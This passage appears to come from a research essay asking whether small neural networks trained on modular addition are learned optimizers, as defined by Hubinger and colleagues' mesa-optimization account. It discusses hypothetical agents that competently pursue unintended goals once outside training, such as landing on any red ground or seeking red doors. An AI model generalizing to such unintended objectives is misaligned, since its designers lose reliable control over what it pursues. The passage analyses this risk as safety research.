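A bigger problem with the literal reading is that it excludes almost nothing. Every classifier that scores its possible labels and outputs the top one would be an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues reject this, writing that image classifiers are "not, in general, themselves performing optimization", although these networks end with the same kind of scoring.

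In their discussion of when learned optimizers are likely, Hubinger and colleagues say that a model which learns the output for every input separately can never be an optimizer. But a model could store such a table as 12,769 lists of logits, each with a 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others, and choose the answer with the largest logit. A literal reading of their definition would count that model as an optimizer, so that reading can't be what they meant.

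On the literal reading, every classifier is a very small optimizer, including a network with random weights, since it also outputs the answer with the largest logit. This reading may be consistent, but it doesn't let us infer from good generalization that a network has learned an optimizer, because networks that generalize badly would qualify equally.

### Search in a single pass

The lack of loops in these networks is a poor argument that they don't search. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of TreeQN, a network whose designers built a tree search into its estimate of each move's value. They also suspect that an ordinary Q-network good at chess would have to learn something like a tree search. Evidence of look-ahead in a 15-layer chess network also suggests that a network can search without loops.

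A single hidden layer is more restrictive because its neurons all act at once, so none can use another's output. The only search it can perform is an exhaustive one, like the version of the Pizza algorithm that tests each candidate with its own neurons. Depth therefore limits the kinds of search that are possible, but finding out whether a network searches at all requires inspecting its weights.

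Hubinger and colleagues offer a conjecture in the other direction, which they call speculative. They suggest that a Boolean circuit (a network of simple logic gates) with the fewest possible gates or layers for solving a problem can't be a learned optimizer. If this is right, pressure towards small or shallow networks should discourage search. The conjecture wouldn't settle the present cases, because nobody has shown that these networks are the smallest that work.

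### From a + b to a + b + 1

A small change to the weights seems to give these networks a new goal. The rule that a neuron's output phase is the sum of its input phases held for Swaroop's clearly periodic neurons even when 30% of the training answers were wrong. Subtracting w from the output phase of every neuron, where w is the angle of one step at that neuron's frequency, changes the logit to

cos(w(a + b + 1 − c))

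The network now outputs a + b + 1 for every pair. If an objective is something in the weights that determines which option scores highest, the output phases look like one.

But the same edit amounts to renaming the answers, since moving each row of the last matrix down one place, and the last row to the top, has the same effect. Renaming the answers in a lookup table would also make it output a + b + 1, and that wouldn't show that the table had a goal. In a network with separate embeddings for the two inputs, one could instead rotate the left embedding by one step, so that the network represents a as a + 1. It would be arbitrary to call one of these edits a change of goal and the other a change in how the network represents its input.

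Renaming the answers also can't give the network a substantially different task. The pairs (1, 5) and (2, 4) both sum to 6, but their products are 5 and 8, so no renaming turns sums into products. A route planner given a new destination can use the same search to find a route that nobody planned in advance. The output phases are more like a thermostat setting, which changes the result without any comparison of alternatives.

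### Whether the network aims at the sum

If objectives are defined by behaviour, the network can fairly be said to have the objective of computing a + b. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that one can assign an objective to any system, even a brick, based on its behaviour. But if the system isn't an optimizer, that objective may be as trivial as giving 1 to whatever the system does and 0 to everything else. They therefore define an optimizer by its internal structure.

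"The network aims at a + b" and "the network computes a + b" are equally short descriptions, and both predict every answer of a fully accurate network. Neither would have much of an advantage in Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agent and device descriptions.

When Nanda and colleagues removed a key frequency from the logits, the loss rose and nothing compensated, whereas one might expect a system that pursues a goal to find another way when something blocks the first. Networks trained without a block of the addition table also got patches of that block wrong, which one would not expect if they were aiming at a + b.

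In *The ground of optimization*, Flint defines an optimizing system as one that moves predictably towards a small set of target states from many starting points, even if something disturbs it along the way. The permutation networks tolerate some disturbance. When Stander and colleagues added zero-mean random noise to the preactivations, accuracy was 99.99% with a standard deviation of 0.1 and 97.8% with a standard deviation of 1.

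This tolerance comes from the margin, though. The noise shifts the logits, and the prediction stays right as long as the shift is smaller than the margin, but no later step corrects the error. Training fits Flint's definition much better, since gradient descent would usually bring the loss back down after a small random change to the weights.

*Selection vs Control* also covers controllers, which the 2019 definition leaves out. The networks don't fit the description of a controller well either, because a controller acts on something over time and these networks produce one list of numbers and stop.

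### What the unexplained parts could hide

None of the explanations is complete. In Nanda and colleagues' transformer, 79 of the 512 neurons did not meet the standard for a good fit, and the Clock formula left 5% of the variance in the logits unexplained. About two thirds of the one-layer networks in Zhong and colleagues' survey had embeddings that didn't form clean circles, and their algorithms are unknown. Any of these unexplained parts might contain a search.

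A network for addition modulo 113 has 12,769 possible inputs, so running them all shows every output it can give for a valid pair. Hubinger and colleagues worry about objectives that agree with the intended one in training but differ from it later. In their example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red, and may turn out to be seeking red things when it meets a blue one. A complete check of the addition table leaves no untested pair where such a difference could appear. Even if the network has an objective, that objective leads to the same answer as a + b modulo 113 on every pair.

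The unexplained parts could still contain a different computation with the same outputs. This is unlikely to matter for the transformer, because keeping only the ten directions of the hidden layer halved the loss, so the network doesn't need the rest of the layer. The network also has only one layer of attention and one of ReLU neurons, which leaves little room for an elaborate search before that point. In the permutation networks that deviate from the ρ-set account, each neuron still combines one value from each input, but nobody knows how the neurons work together. The networks without clean circles are even less well understood, and they shouldn't be counted as examples of computation without search until someone has analyzed them.

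Researchers can check every entry in a small table, but most possible inputs to a large model will never be tested, so an unexplained 5% could matter a great deal.

### From accurate answers to learned optimizers

The networks that researchers have explained well get every unseen pair right using fixed sums, averages and comparisons. They are counterexamples to the inference that a network which gets every unseen case right, and so seems to pursue correct answers, must have learned to optimize. If the final scoring counts as a search, then so does the scoring in an untrained network, which also scores every answer, and accuracy is not evidence of search.

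Counterexamples refute the rule that good generalization implies a learned optimizer, but they don't show whether accurate generalization makes search more likely in other tasks. Hubinger and colleagues never claimed that rule. They expected search mainly in varied tasks and suggested that keeping tasks narrow could make it less likely. Modular addition is very narrow, since one formula covers every pair of inputs. Their account predicts no search here, so finding none is little evidence about whether models search when playing chess or running a company.

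For harder tasks, the disagreement is about what success requires. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* bases its argument on the resources that search uses. That argument covers only inner search, and the post allows that training might still favour control or goal-directed behaviour. In *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, Gillen says he no longer hopes that language models could be useful without containing goals. He now thinks that useful superhuman abilities require an algorithm that models why actions lead to certain outcomes and chooses them for that reason, since nothing else would cope with new obstacles. The addition networks don't settle this disagreement, because modular addition involves no new obstacles.

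Barnett argues in *malign generalization without internal search* that an agent that only switches between learned rules, without searching, can remain competent in new situations while pursuing something its designers did not intend. In his example, an agent learns to land a spacecraft on a pad that is always red in training. It may learn to fire its thrusters according to where the red ground is, and then land skilfully in the wrong place when something else is red. A comment on the post compares this to ants, whose simple rules for following one another usually help the colony find food but can trap them in a circle until they die.

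Hubinger and colleagues allow for such cases. They mainly worry about a system that steadily pursues a coherent but unsafe objective, and they assume that search is enough to produce one, though they say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.
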